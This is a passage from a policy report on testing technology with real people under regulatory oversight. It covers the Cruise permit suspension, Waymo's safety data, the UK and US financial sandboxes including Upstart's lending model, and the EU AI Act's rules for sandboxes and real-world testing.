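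Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed video that ended when the car first stopped and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, but poor internet connections had interfered with playing it to officials. It also found that nobody had told the officials about the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about.

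On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It gave four legal grounds:

- the cars' performance showed that they were not safe for public operation;
- the company had misrepresented information about their safety;
- its conduct made further testing an unreasonable risk to the public;
- public safety required an immediate suspension.

The second ground mattered a great deal because one crash, which another driver had started, was little evidence of how often Cruise's cars injured people. Proving that they were more dangerous than human drivers could have taken years. When a developer withholds information, the regulator can no longer rely on the evidence behind the permit, which is a reason to act immediately. But the DMV discovered the problem only because another agency had better information. Requiring the complete recording of every serious crash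 from the start would have been safer than depending on what the company chose to show in a meeting.

The stages also made suspension easier. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the DMV could return the company to an earlier stage without banning it from the roads.

Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the United States two days later, and recalled 950 of them in November to change the software. Its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it paid $112,500 in a settlement with the Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, because its crash reports had left out the dragging. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. Losing permission to operate did Cruise much more harm than these payments, which were very small compared with the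 more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company. Cruise never regained permission to run its driverless service in California, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has since produced the best evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, covers the company's driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares the cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas.

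Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers were. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo's cars also had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections that led to any reported injury, with a narrower interval of 87% to 99%. They had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

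This is strong evidence, though it has limits. Waymo's employees did the analysis, using mileage that Waymo supplied. Human drivers don't report every minor injury, so the researchers had to estimate the missing ones. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking. The study left out motorways and covered cities with little snow. Waymo also kept updating its software, so the result is an average over many versions, while passengers ride with the latest one.

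The study also cannot show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3/*n* bound, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

The study was possible because researchers could combine crash reports, mileage and a baseline for human drivers. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, whichever state permit they hold. Waymo publishes its driverless miles, and police records supply the human baseline. The FAA's drone data lacked a reliable measure of how much drones flew and had no good baseline for comparison.

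The annual test reports that California requires from companies have been much less useful. They count how often a car "disengages", meaning that the software hands over control or the test driver takes it. But a company can lower this number by choosing easy streets or telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Also, while a safety driver is there to catch mistakes, the regulator learns only how the person and the machine perform together. The same problem arises with the drone's visual observer and the doctor who checks every renewal from Larkfield's AI. To find out how the machine performs alone, the regulator has to allow a few unsupervised trips and record them well.

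Crash rates also miss problems that don't cause crashes or that affect a whole fleet at once. In late 2025, Austin's school district documented Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses while children could be crossing, and Waymo recalled its software. That December, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could often treat a dark light as a stop sign, but some sent requests to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood still in the road. A trial with 30 cars would probably not have revealed this backlog, however many miles they drove.

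### Rules for driverless cars

The Cruise case showed that the DMV had no official option between asking a company to cut its fleet and suspending it. In 2025 the DMV proposed adding restrictions on the number of cars, or on where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. The same proposal would require a company with ordinary cars to complete at least 50,000 test miles at each stage before applying for the next. A minimum is better than none, but 50,000 miles is far too few to measure the rate of serious injuries, so the DMV would still have to judge the quality of the tests. A separate California law lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer from July 2026, since there is no driver to ticket.

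Under federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale. It can investigate defects and seek a recall. A car with ordinary controls needs no special federal permission to drive itself. A company that removes the steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written for cars with a human driver. As of 2025, such an exemption covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

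The federal limit therefore applies to unusual car designs, not to untested driving software. Each state decides whether a company has to try that software in stages. Texas, where Waymo also carries passengers, required no state permit for driverless cars until it passed a law in 2025 to introduce one.

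## What did financial regulatory sandboxes achieve?

Firms that entered the UK's regulatory sandbox found it easier to raise money, but hardly anyone has measured whether their customers gained. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, announced the sandbox, the first of its kind, in 2015 and opened it to applicants in June 2016. More than 50 countries have since set up their own. Finance is one of the easier fields in which to test new products on real people, because a firm can often refund a customer who loses money, whereas the maker of a driverless car can't undo an injury.

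### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the first year. The FCA took firms in groups, with two six-month test periods a year, and gave each firm a case officer. To get in, a firm had to meet five criteria:

- it carried out or supported financial business in the UK;
- its idea was genuinely new;
- consumers stood to benefit in some identifiable way;
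- it needed the sandbox to test the idea;
- it was ready to start.

Most start-ups needed the FCA's authorisation to do business, so the tool it used most was a restricted authorisation. This covered only the activities in the firm's test, up to the volume set in the test plan, such as 500 customers. The FCA could also waive a rule, give the firm individual guidance on how the rules applied to its product, or confirm by letter that it would take no enforcement action.

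To get a restricted authorisation in the British sandbox, a firm still had to show that it was fit to do the business it wanted to test, by meeting requirements in proportion to the test. Some start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance couldn't meet the requirements for an insurer, even for a small trial. They could instead sell policies that an established insurer underwrote.

Every firm also needed an exit plan so that it could end the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. The FCA then added safeguards suited to each product.

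| Product | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Money transfers through a digital currency | The money disappears on the way | The firm guarantees a full refund |
| A promise to sell a customer's house within 90 days, or else lend 95% of its value without interest | The firm can't fund the loans it has promised | The firm holds extra capital |
| Automated financial advice | The advice is unsuitable | A qualified adviser checks it |

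In one of the advice tests, customers received the software's report immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. This design is better than using a safety driver in a car because the software finishes its work before the adviser intervenes, so the firm can count how often the adviser disagrees with its advice.

Before leaving the sandbox, each firm had to give the FCA a final report on the results. According to Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018), firms broadly supported the sandbox but found this stage confusing and wanted more clarity about how to leave.

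### What the FCA counted

In the first year of the FCA's sandbox, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those had started testing by the time of its review. Three-quarters of the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. Most firms with a restricted authorisation later received full authorisation. At least 40% of the firms that completed a test received investment during or after it.

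These are good numbers, but the firms might have done just as well without the sandbox. The FCA had picked about a third of the applicants, partly for being promising and ready, and it had no comparison group. It also said it was too early to draw robust conclusions about the effect on competition.

A few of the tests measured outcomes that matter to customers. One firm sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative it found. A bank and a technology company tested a savings product, and its users saved significantly more than a control group of similar customers. The savings result is stronger because the test had a control group, and it shows that a sandbox can produce this kind of evidence when the test is designed for it.

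There is much less evidence on harm. The FCA reported that all tests had kept to its standard safeguards, but gave no figures for complaints or customers' losses. The one firm that used its exit plan did so because too few people wanted the product, so no exit plan had yet been used to stop a harmful test. Even if none of the 41 tests had harmed a customer, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one test in 14, by the 3/*n* bound.

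### Did the sandbox bring in the money?

The best-known independent evidence is about funding. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox and were 50% more likely to raise any. Entry also improved their chances of surviving and led to more patents. The data run from early 2014 to mid-2019, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, so they include more than two years before the sandbox opened.

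The FCA tries to choose good firms, which would probably raise more money than the others even if the sandbox did nothing. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later. The FCA chose both groups, so they should differ less in quality. An earlier version of the paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, compared participants with firms that did not enter and found similar results.

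Using staggered entry is sensible, but it doesn't by itself remove the whole problem, because firms don't enter at random. The FCA wants them to be ready to test, and a start-up at that stage is probably also about to look for investors, so some of the money might have arrived then anyway.

Cornelli and colleagues suggest that investors funded sandbox firms because the sandbox gave investors better information about them and reduced the cost or uncertainty of regulation. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review of the first decade, Allen (2025) points out that investors may simply have treated selection as a "stamp of approval", which Cornelli and colleagues don't rule out. If that explains most of the effect, the FCA could have achieved much the same result by selecting firms without testing them. Nine of the first 50 firms were accepted but never tested. Comparing their funding with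 that of the tested firms could help separate the two explanations, though nine is too few to settle the question.

Cornelli and colleagues, quoted by Allen, caution that more capital for young firms doesn't necessarily mean that a sandbox makes society better off, because regulators also have to protect consumers and keep the financial system stable. A firm that sells harmful loans can also raise capital, survive and file patents.

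### Riskwashing, and what regulators learn

Customers may also see a place in the sandbox as a stamp of approval. Brown and Piroska call this "riskwashing", meaning that a regulator's involvement makes a product look less risky without making it much safer. The FCA would reply that its involvement does make products safer, through refunds, capital and checks by advisers. This seems largely right for the tests in its review. But many of those safeguards apply only during the test, and the product keeps its reputation afterwards. A customer who signs up two years later may still hear that the product "went through the FCA's sandbox", even if it has ten times as many users by then and nobody checks its advice any more.

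Allen also criticizes sandboxes as a way for regulators to learn, which is their other supposed benefit. Firms apply to a sandbox when their products fit the existing rules badly, so the regulator learns nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply or that claim the rules don't apply to them. The regulator also hears mostly from the firms it chose to help, and may start to see the market as they do. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, add that special treatment may be unfair to a participant's competitors.

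The FCA says that it shares what it learns from the tests with its supervisors and policymakers. In one quite convincing example from its review, banks refused to open accounts for several sandbox firms, especially those using digital currencies, and the FCA saw first-hand that some of these looked like blanket refusals. But regulators could often learn such things by talking to start-ups. A 2019 report for the United Nations, which Allen cites, concluded that most regulatory questions raised by sandbox tests could be resolved without live customers. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated how much money and staff a sandbox would need.

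This is a good reason to ask for the learning goal in advance. A meeting is a cheaper way than a trial to find out which rule applies to a product. A trial is worth the expense when the question is one that depends on how customers behave, as it did for the savings product.

Allen's most serious evidence comes from Canada, where provincial regulators let cryptocurrency trading platforms operate under adapted rules. The platforms were supposed to comply with ordinary securities law once they left the sandbox, but when the time came they still couldn't. According to the law professor Douglas Sarro, whose study Allen describes, enforcing the law would in practice have closed the businesses, so the regulators extended the exemptions. By then the platforms had customers and employees who would have suffered from a closure, and the same pressure kept Oyster Creek running on its provisional licence.

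Sarro also found that the Canadian regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities or had already hurt enough consumers to attract public attention. This is a poor result, because a sandbox is supposed to reveal unfamiliar risks early.

Most start-ups in the British sandbox received a limited version of the permission they would need later, so those that succeeded had already met some of the final requirements. The Canadian platforms, however, received exemptions from requirements they had no clear way to meet. Before admitting a firm, a regulator should ask how the firm will comply when the exemption ends. If the firm has no plausible way to comply, the regulator is in effect deciding whether to change the law, and should do so openly.

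Allen argues that policymakers should be wary of sandboxes for AI, which [the EU now requires its members to provide]. She says generative AI makes too many mistakes to be worth relaxing rules for, but her examples are from 2024 and early 2025 and have dated quickly. More convincingly, she argues that loosening rules makes most sense in an industry where little is changing, and that AI companies already have plenty of money and strong incentives to innovate.

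### A lending model that kept changing

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried a looser arrangement with Upstart, a company that uses an AI model to decide how much a person can borrow and at what interest rate. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. A lender can break this law even if its model isn't given an applicant's race, because other facts, such as an address, can indicate it indirectly.

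In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart its first no-action letter, which is a promise not to take enforcement action over specified conduct. In a second letter, the CFPB (2020) promised for 36 months not to pursue Upstart for discrimination arising from the model, as the company had described it in its application. In return, Upstart had to:

- tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them;
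- test regularly whether the model treated some groups worse or predicted less accurately for them;
- look for less discriminatory versions that would still meet its business needs;
- compare the model with others on how many people could get credit.

The letter set no limit on the number of loans. In 2021, banks using Upstart's platform made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB. Unlike the FCA's small tests, this was full-scale use with reporting duties.

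On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to the model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them, and Upstart responded by asking it to end the no-action letter almost immediately. According to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company’s request to end no action letter* (2022), the company said it had to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change. This was a reasonable concern, since a model trained on borrowers in good times may misjudge them when the economy worsens. The CFPB ended the letter on 8 June, eight weeks after Upstart announced the changes.

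The CFPB said in its order that it had never endorsed the model and had not done the analysis needed to tell whether the model broke the discrimination law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). It worried that the public might think otherwise, and said that continuing the letter responsibly would require more rigorous monitoring. So after almost five years of special treatment and regular test results, the CFPB still had no view on the main question. This is a clear case of riskwashing, although the CFPB had stated in the letter that it was not an endorsement.

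The ending also shows how weak the conditions were. Cruise had to take its driverless cars off the road when California suspended its permits, but Upstart could keep lending after it lost its letter, and could change its model without notifying the CFPB or waiting for it. The discrimination law applied to Upstart in full again, and the CFPB kept its ordinary powers to demand information. A company will accept conditions on an optional benefit only while it thinks the benefit outweighs the burden.

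This conflict will recur as models change, because a regulator that reviews every update from scratch will always be too slow. The CFPB and Upstart could have agreed in advance on tests that new versions had to pass. Upstart could have run the old and new versions on the same applications and compared their decisions before the new one affected anyone. If the gaps between groups stayed within an agreed limit, the new version could have handled 1% of loans, or about 250 a week at Upstart's size. Within a month or two, that would be enough to detect a large change in who gets approved, but not to learn who repays.

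A month before the order, the CFPB said that its no-action letters and its own sandbox had "proved to be ineffective", Banking Dive reports.

### Live tests of AI in British finance

The FCA, by contrast, now runs two programmes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system in real markets. These firms get help from FCA staff and from Advai, an AI testing specialist.

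The first group joined in October 2025 and included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then named eight firms for a second group, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian. This group began testing in April 2026. Their projects include helping people choose investments, explaining credit scores, detecting money laundering, and making "agentic payments", in which an AI system pays for things on a customer's behalf.

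These firms mainly get advice. The FCA has no separate licence for AI, so a bank doesn't have to pass Live Testing before it uses a new system. Compared with the original sandbox, this lowers the risk that an exemption will outlast the test, but it also gives the FCA less to withhold if a test goes badly, so it would have to use its ordinary powers over the firm. The stamp of approval remains a problem, though perhaps a smaller one for Barclays than for a little-known start-up.

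Demand from firms is strong. The FCA told MPs in October 2026 that applications to its AI Lab and Supercharged Sandbox had risen by about 50% in a year, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Like most of the figures from 2017, this one measures demand.

On 19 October 2026 the FCA also published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that they draw on ordinary supervision and a separate review as well as Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. This mix of sources makes it hard to say what the tests contributed. Some firms had put AI tools into use before deciding who was responsible for them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Upstart problem also arose inside other firms, which had not adapted their monitoring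 as their systems changed, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports.

The FCA does not plan new rules for AI, and it told MPs that its priority was to make full use of its existing powers. Earlier in 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee had accused financial regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to serious harm. Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA's AI testing initiative* reports that the Bank of England rejected that description. Live Testing could help the FCA answer the criticism if it shows how the systems affected customers. The second group's tests were due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be most useful if it included how many customers each system dealt with, how often it made a mistake that cost them money, and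 whether any firm decided not to launch.

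## How does the EU AI Act allow high-risk AI to be tested before approval?

The EU's AI Act lets a company test a high-risk AI system on real people before showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The company can run the test in a regulatory sandbox or under supervision outside one. "High-risk" covers two groups of systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and cars, and an AI system can be high-risk if it's a safety component of one of those products.

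Most high-risk systems never get an official approval like the FDA's. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. An independent body takes part in the assessment of many medical devices, but the maker of a hiring tool assesses its own product. An official who reads the plan for a test may be the only outsider to examine the tool before it goes on sale.

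The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that the Act covers testing in real-world conditions but mostly not laboratory testing. Calling a product a "beta" doesn't exempt it, because giving it away can still count as putting it on the market. A real-world test that meets all the Act's conditions doesn't count as putting the product on the market, so a company can run one before the conformity assessment.

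### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed most of the high-risk rules and widened the options for testing.

| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state needs a working sandbox by | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| EU-level sandbox for companies | None | The EU's AI Office may set one up for some systems, including those built on the provider's own general-purpose model |
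| Real-world tests inside a sandbox | Separate testing plan | Part of the sandbox plan |
| Real-world tests outside a sandbox | Annex III uses | Also products such as medical devices and, if a member state allows it, cars, aircraft and machinery |
| Main duties for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. But it did not delay the rules for real-world tests of Annex III systems, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

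For about a year, this gives companies a poor incentive, because the more careful ones have more rules to follow. In 2027, a company that formally tests a hiring tool needs permission and the consent of every applicant, while one that simply sells its tool to employers needs neither under the Act, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. If the tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the main duties will generally apply to it afterwards only if its design changes significantly.

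### Testing inside a sandbox

Sandboxes are voluntary and open to applications from any provider of an innovative AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk. Authorities must answer applications within three months. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while draft EU rules would let authorities recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

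The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. The plan describes the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methods and requirements, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the company will test on real people, the two must also agree on safeguards. The authority checks most of the conditions that apply to tests outside a sandbox, but Article 76 lets it lift two: the time limit and the specific duty to protect vulnerable participants. Lifting the time limit makes sense for a slow test under close supervision, but it is hard to see why supervision should excuse a company from its specific duty to vulnerable participants.

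Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, a company could train a tumour detector on old hospital scans if the system serves a substantial public interest, such as public health, and anonymous or artificial data wouldn't be good enough. A commercial hiring tool would probably not qualify. The company must keep the scans in a separate, protected environment and delete them when its participation ends or the retention period runs out. The permission doesn't cover decisions that affect the patients, such as using the detector to decide their treatment.

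The sandbox also protects companies from some fines. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined under the Act, although it remains liable for damage its experiment causes to other people. The protection covers fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance on complying with it. This is fair because the company can ask the authority awkward questions without risking a fine, while people harmed by the experiment, such as a patient whose tumour the detector missed, can still sue.

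If the authority finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company has to reduce it. If no effective fix is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently.

At the end of sandbox testing, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and what both sides learned. The company can also request written proof of the activities it successfully completed, according to Bluenote Logic's guide to the Act's obligations. Neither document certifies that the system conforms. Independent assessors and market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

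That is useful to a company whose product needs an independent assessment. The maker of a hiring tool doesn't need one, so the report will mostly help it if an authority investigates later, or when it is selling to employers. Using the report to sell raises the same problem of riskwashing as in the financial sandboxes. An employer may treat the report as an endorsement without reading it, and often won't be able to read it, because the authority can publish it only if the company agrees.

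### A hiring tool outside a sandbox

Article 60 sets the conditions for testing outside a sandbox, and Article 61 covers consent. Suppose a company called Pellworth has an AI that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and wants to test it at a retailer in one EU country before selling it in 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Pellworth sends its testing plan to the market surveillance authority |
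| 31 March 2027 | The authority's 30 days to answer run out |
| 12 April 2027 | With the test approved and registered, the first applicants who consented enter it |
| 14 June 2027 | Pellworth finds that the tool marks down people returning from parental leave, and that some of them were rejected |
| 29 June 2027 | Normal deadline for reporting this as a serious incident |
| 12 October 2027 | The six-month limit runs out |
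| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for hiring tools begin |
| 12 April 2028 | Latest possible end of the test, if Pellworth extends it |

The plan must cover the test's aims and methods, where and when it will take place, which people it will involve, and how Pellworth will monitor it. The authority has to approve both the plan and the test, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, both are approved by default unless national law requires an explicit decision, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*.

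With a deadline, the retailer Pellworth knows when it can start. But the deadline also allows a test on thousands of people to begin without any official having read the plan, most likely in a country whose authority has too few staff. The authority can still inspect without notice, demand changes, or suspend or end the test later. A better rule would treat silence as approval only for tests that can't affect anyone, such as ranking applicants whom recruiters have already hired or rejected.

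**Registration.** Pellworth must register the test in an EU database under a unique number. The entry names the companies involved, describes the system and summarises the test plan, as *Annex IX* specifies. Unless Pellworth agrees to make the entry public, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can read it, so a journalist or trade union couldn't look up which employers are testing hiring tools. Each applicant receives the number and contact details for Pellworth or its representative.

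**Consent.** Before an applicant takes part, Pellworth must explain the test's purpose, its likely inconveniences and how long it will last. It must also tell her that she can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and how to ask for the AI's recommendation to be reversed or disregarded. If she leaves, she can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of her personal data.

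The consent must be freely given, which is difficult when the person asking may give you a job. An applicant may suspect that refusing will make her look uncooperative, despite any assurances on the form. The retailer could reduce this pressure by having Pellworth collect the answers and by not telling recruiters who refused. Applicants who refuse would also need the same chance of an interview as those who consent.

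**Reversible decisions.** It must be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions. That rules out a simple test in which the tool rejects people automatically and the retailer fills the jobs. Instead, the retailer could show recruiters the ranking but hold every rejection for three weeks while a second recruiter, who hasn't seen the ranking, reviews the application. It could also keep some jobs open until the review is finished. This protects applicants but, like testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, it won't show how the tool performs for customers who don't check its output.

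Pellworth's test might be too small to show whether the tool discriminates against people with a disability. Suppose 2,000 people apply and 1,200 consent to the test, of whom 60 report a disability. If the tool shortlists 20% of applicants and treats everybody alike, it should shortlist about 12 of the 60. If it shortlisted only seven, Pellworth couldn't be confident that anything was wrong, because chance alone would produce a result that low in about one test in 15. Yet a real gap of this size would hurt a lot of people once thousands of employers used the tool. The 800 people who refused may also differ from those who agreed, for example if people with a disability are more wary of the software.

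Pellworth needs health data to run this check, and EU law protects such data strictly. The Omnibus moved the permission to use such data for detecting bias into a new Article 4a and extended it to more kinds of AI system and to the organisations that use them. Pellworth may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be good enough. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

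**Incidents.** The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. When Pellworth discovers the discrimination on 14 June, it must reduce the harm immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It normally has 15 days to report the incident, or two if the breach is widespread. Applicants can also claim compensation under ordinary liability law. Pellworth doesn't get the protection from fines that sandbox participants have.

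The test can last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. Pellworth can extend it by up to six more months without a second approval if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs the extension. This extension rule is the weakest part of the time limit, because Pellworth will have real results by October and the authority could make a much better decision then than in March. Requiring a new approval at that point would make the extension depend on those results.

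When the test ends, Pellworth must report the final outcomes to the authority. If it wants to sell the tool in 2028, it still has to complete the conformity assessment. Article 60 doesn't treat a successful test as approval, so unlike a drug with accelerated approval, the tool can't stay in use while Pellworth finishes gathering its evidence.

### Where consent or reversal isn't required

Police can take part in a test without the consent of the people whose data it uses, if asking for consent would prevent the test. For example, if a company's software searches phone records for signs of organised crime, asking the suspects for consent would warn them. When a test goes ahead without consent, the test and its outcome must have no negative effect on the people whose data it uses, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

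This is stricter than the rule for Pellworth, whose test may inconvenience an applicant as long as she has agreed, but it is very hard to check. If the software wrongly links a man to a gang and a detective remembers his name, the test has harmed him, but he can't complain because he doesn't know he was part of it. The test's entry in the EU database is in a secure non-public section. Deleting his data protects his privacy, but it may also remove the evidence of what happened. An independent inspector should at least examine such a test before the data is deleted. The simplest safeguard is to test the software on closed cases and withhold the results from detectives working on live ones.

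The Omnibus made another exception for AI in products such as cars, aircraft, trains and, since July, machinery. Under the new Article 60a, member states may allow real-world tests of these systems if they first write a national framework and notify the Commission. The company and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. The framework must also ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

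But Article 60a leaves out both the duty to register the test in the EU database and the condition that people can reverse the AI's decisions. Leaving out reversal is understandable, since nobody can undo a crane's movement after it has dropped its load. However, reversal was the condition that limited the harm from mistakes, so a framework without it needs physical limits, such as a maximum speed or an area closed to the public.

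Consent also protects fewer people in these tests, because the Act requires it only from participants. The pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged in San Francisco had not consented. A national framework can't get consent from everyone on a street, so it should require evidence from closed-track tests before a vehicle first drives in traffic.

### The sandboxes so far

Spain started first, creating a pilot sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In April 2025 it selected 12 high-risk systems from fields including hiring, biometrics, critical infrastructure, essential services, machinery and medical diagnostics. The Act's high-risk duties didn't yet apply, so the pilot had no duties to relax. Instead, companies and officials worked out what compliance would require, and Spain has since published practical guides that draw on this work. Companies that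 never entered the sandbox can use the guides too, but the pilot doesn't show whether a sandbox can stop a harmful test.

Other member states have until August 2027 to set up a working sandbox, so a country without one in December 2026 is not breaking the law. The AI Office has to publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which will make missed deadlines easy to see. Tests outside sandboxes will have no similar check as long as companies can keep their database entries private. Few companies have much reason to register a test before December 2027, since until then they can launch a system without meeting the main high-risk duties.

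The Commission has also been slow to write the common rules for sandboxes. It prepared a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), and asked for comments that winter. In its formal comments, the EU's data protection supervisor says the draft sets common rules for every sandbox created under the Act (EDPS, 2026). The Commission still hadn't adopted the rules in April 2026, four months before the original deadline for the sandboxes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The Omnibus then required the rules to also cover how sandboxes are governed and how data protection authorities take part.

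The European Parliamentary Research Service also warned that some countries may give their sandboxes far more money and staff than others, and that companies might choose the less strict ones. This could undermine exit reports, because assessors across the EU may receive them from sandboxes of very different quality. Common rules would help only if they specified what a report must contain, such as the number of people in a test and every serious incident.

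*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that sandboxes have to attract companies. Protection from fines is worth little before the high-risk duties apply, because companies can't yet be fined for breaching them. A sandbox can still offer advice and access to data, but a large company may already have lawyers who know the Act better than the officials running the sandbox.

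### Is it fair to test before conformity is shown?

The best argument for these tests is that they provide some evidence of conformity that can't be obtained any other way. Pellworth can run its tool on old applications, but those won't show whether recruiters follow a bad ranking or applicants learn to write for the software. If the law banned the test, these problems would first affect applicants at the first employer to buy the tool. Those applicants might not have been asked for consent, and their rejections might not be held for review.

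Authorities also learn from sandboxes. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that "evidence-based regulatory learning" is one of the Act's stated aims for them, and that authorities must report what they learn and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecoms and other networks, adds in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the results should be available to everyone developing AI. This would answer the complaint that sandboxes help only the companies inside them, but sharing results is harder if companies can keep their exit reports private.

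The blog argues more broadly that the Act creates an "experimental infrastructure" that also determines "who bears technological uncertainty". In Pellworth's test, the applicants bear most of it. They risk being ranked wrongly, while Pellworth gets the data and the retailer may get a cheaper way to hire. Medical research has a similar imbalance, but a patient in a drug trial may at least benefit from the drug, whereas a good warehouse worker gains very little from having software rank her application.

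This objection is strong for people who can't refuse or don't know they are in a test, such as the suspects and the pedestrian. It is much weaker for Pellworth's applicants if the retailer treats those who refuse the same as those who agree. A ban on such tests would probably leave future applicants worse off, because employers would buy tools that nobody had tried on real people under supervision.

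But none of Article 60's conditions expressly requires a company to show, before the first person takes part, that its system works reasonably well in the laboratory. Drug companies must provide laboratory and usually animal evidence before giving a new drug to volunteers. Pellworth could provide similar evidence at little cost by running its tool on several thousand past applications and reporting the error rates for men, women and older applicants. The Commission can specify what a real-world testing plan must contain, so it could require such evidence without another change to the Act.

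## How have other AI sandboxes and provisional approvals worked?

The EU's sandboxes are mostly too new to judge, but Germany, Britain and Utah have published results from their own programmes. Some programmes temporarily suspend a rule. Others help a company collect the evidence required for approval, or help a regulator work out what evidence to ask for.

| Programme | Effect on the rules | What the evidence is for | What gets published |
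|---|---|---|---|
| German provisional listing | Insurers must pay for an app before its maker proves a benefit | A permanent listing | Each app's status, and yearly figures from the insurers |
| American change control plans | A company can make updates that the FDA approved in advance | The company's own check on each update | Generally not the results of those checks |
| British AI Airlock | None | New guidance from the regulator | Findings, including the companies' case studies |
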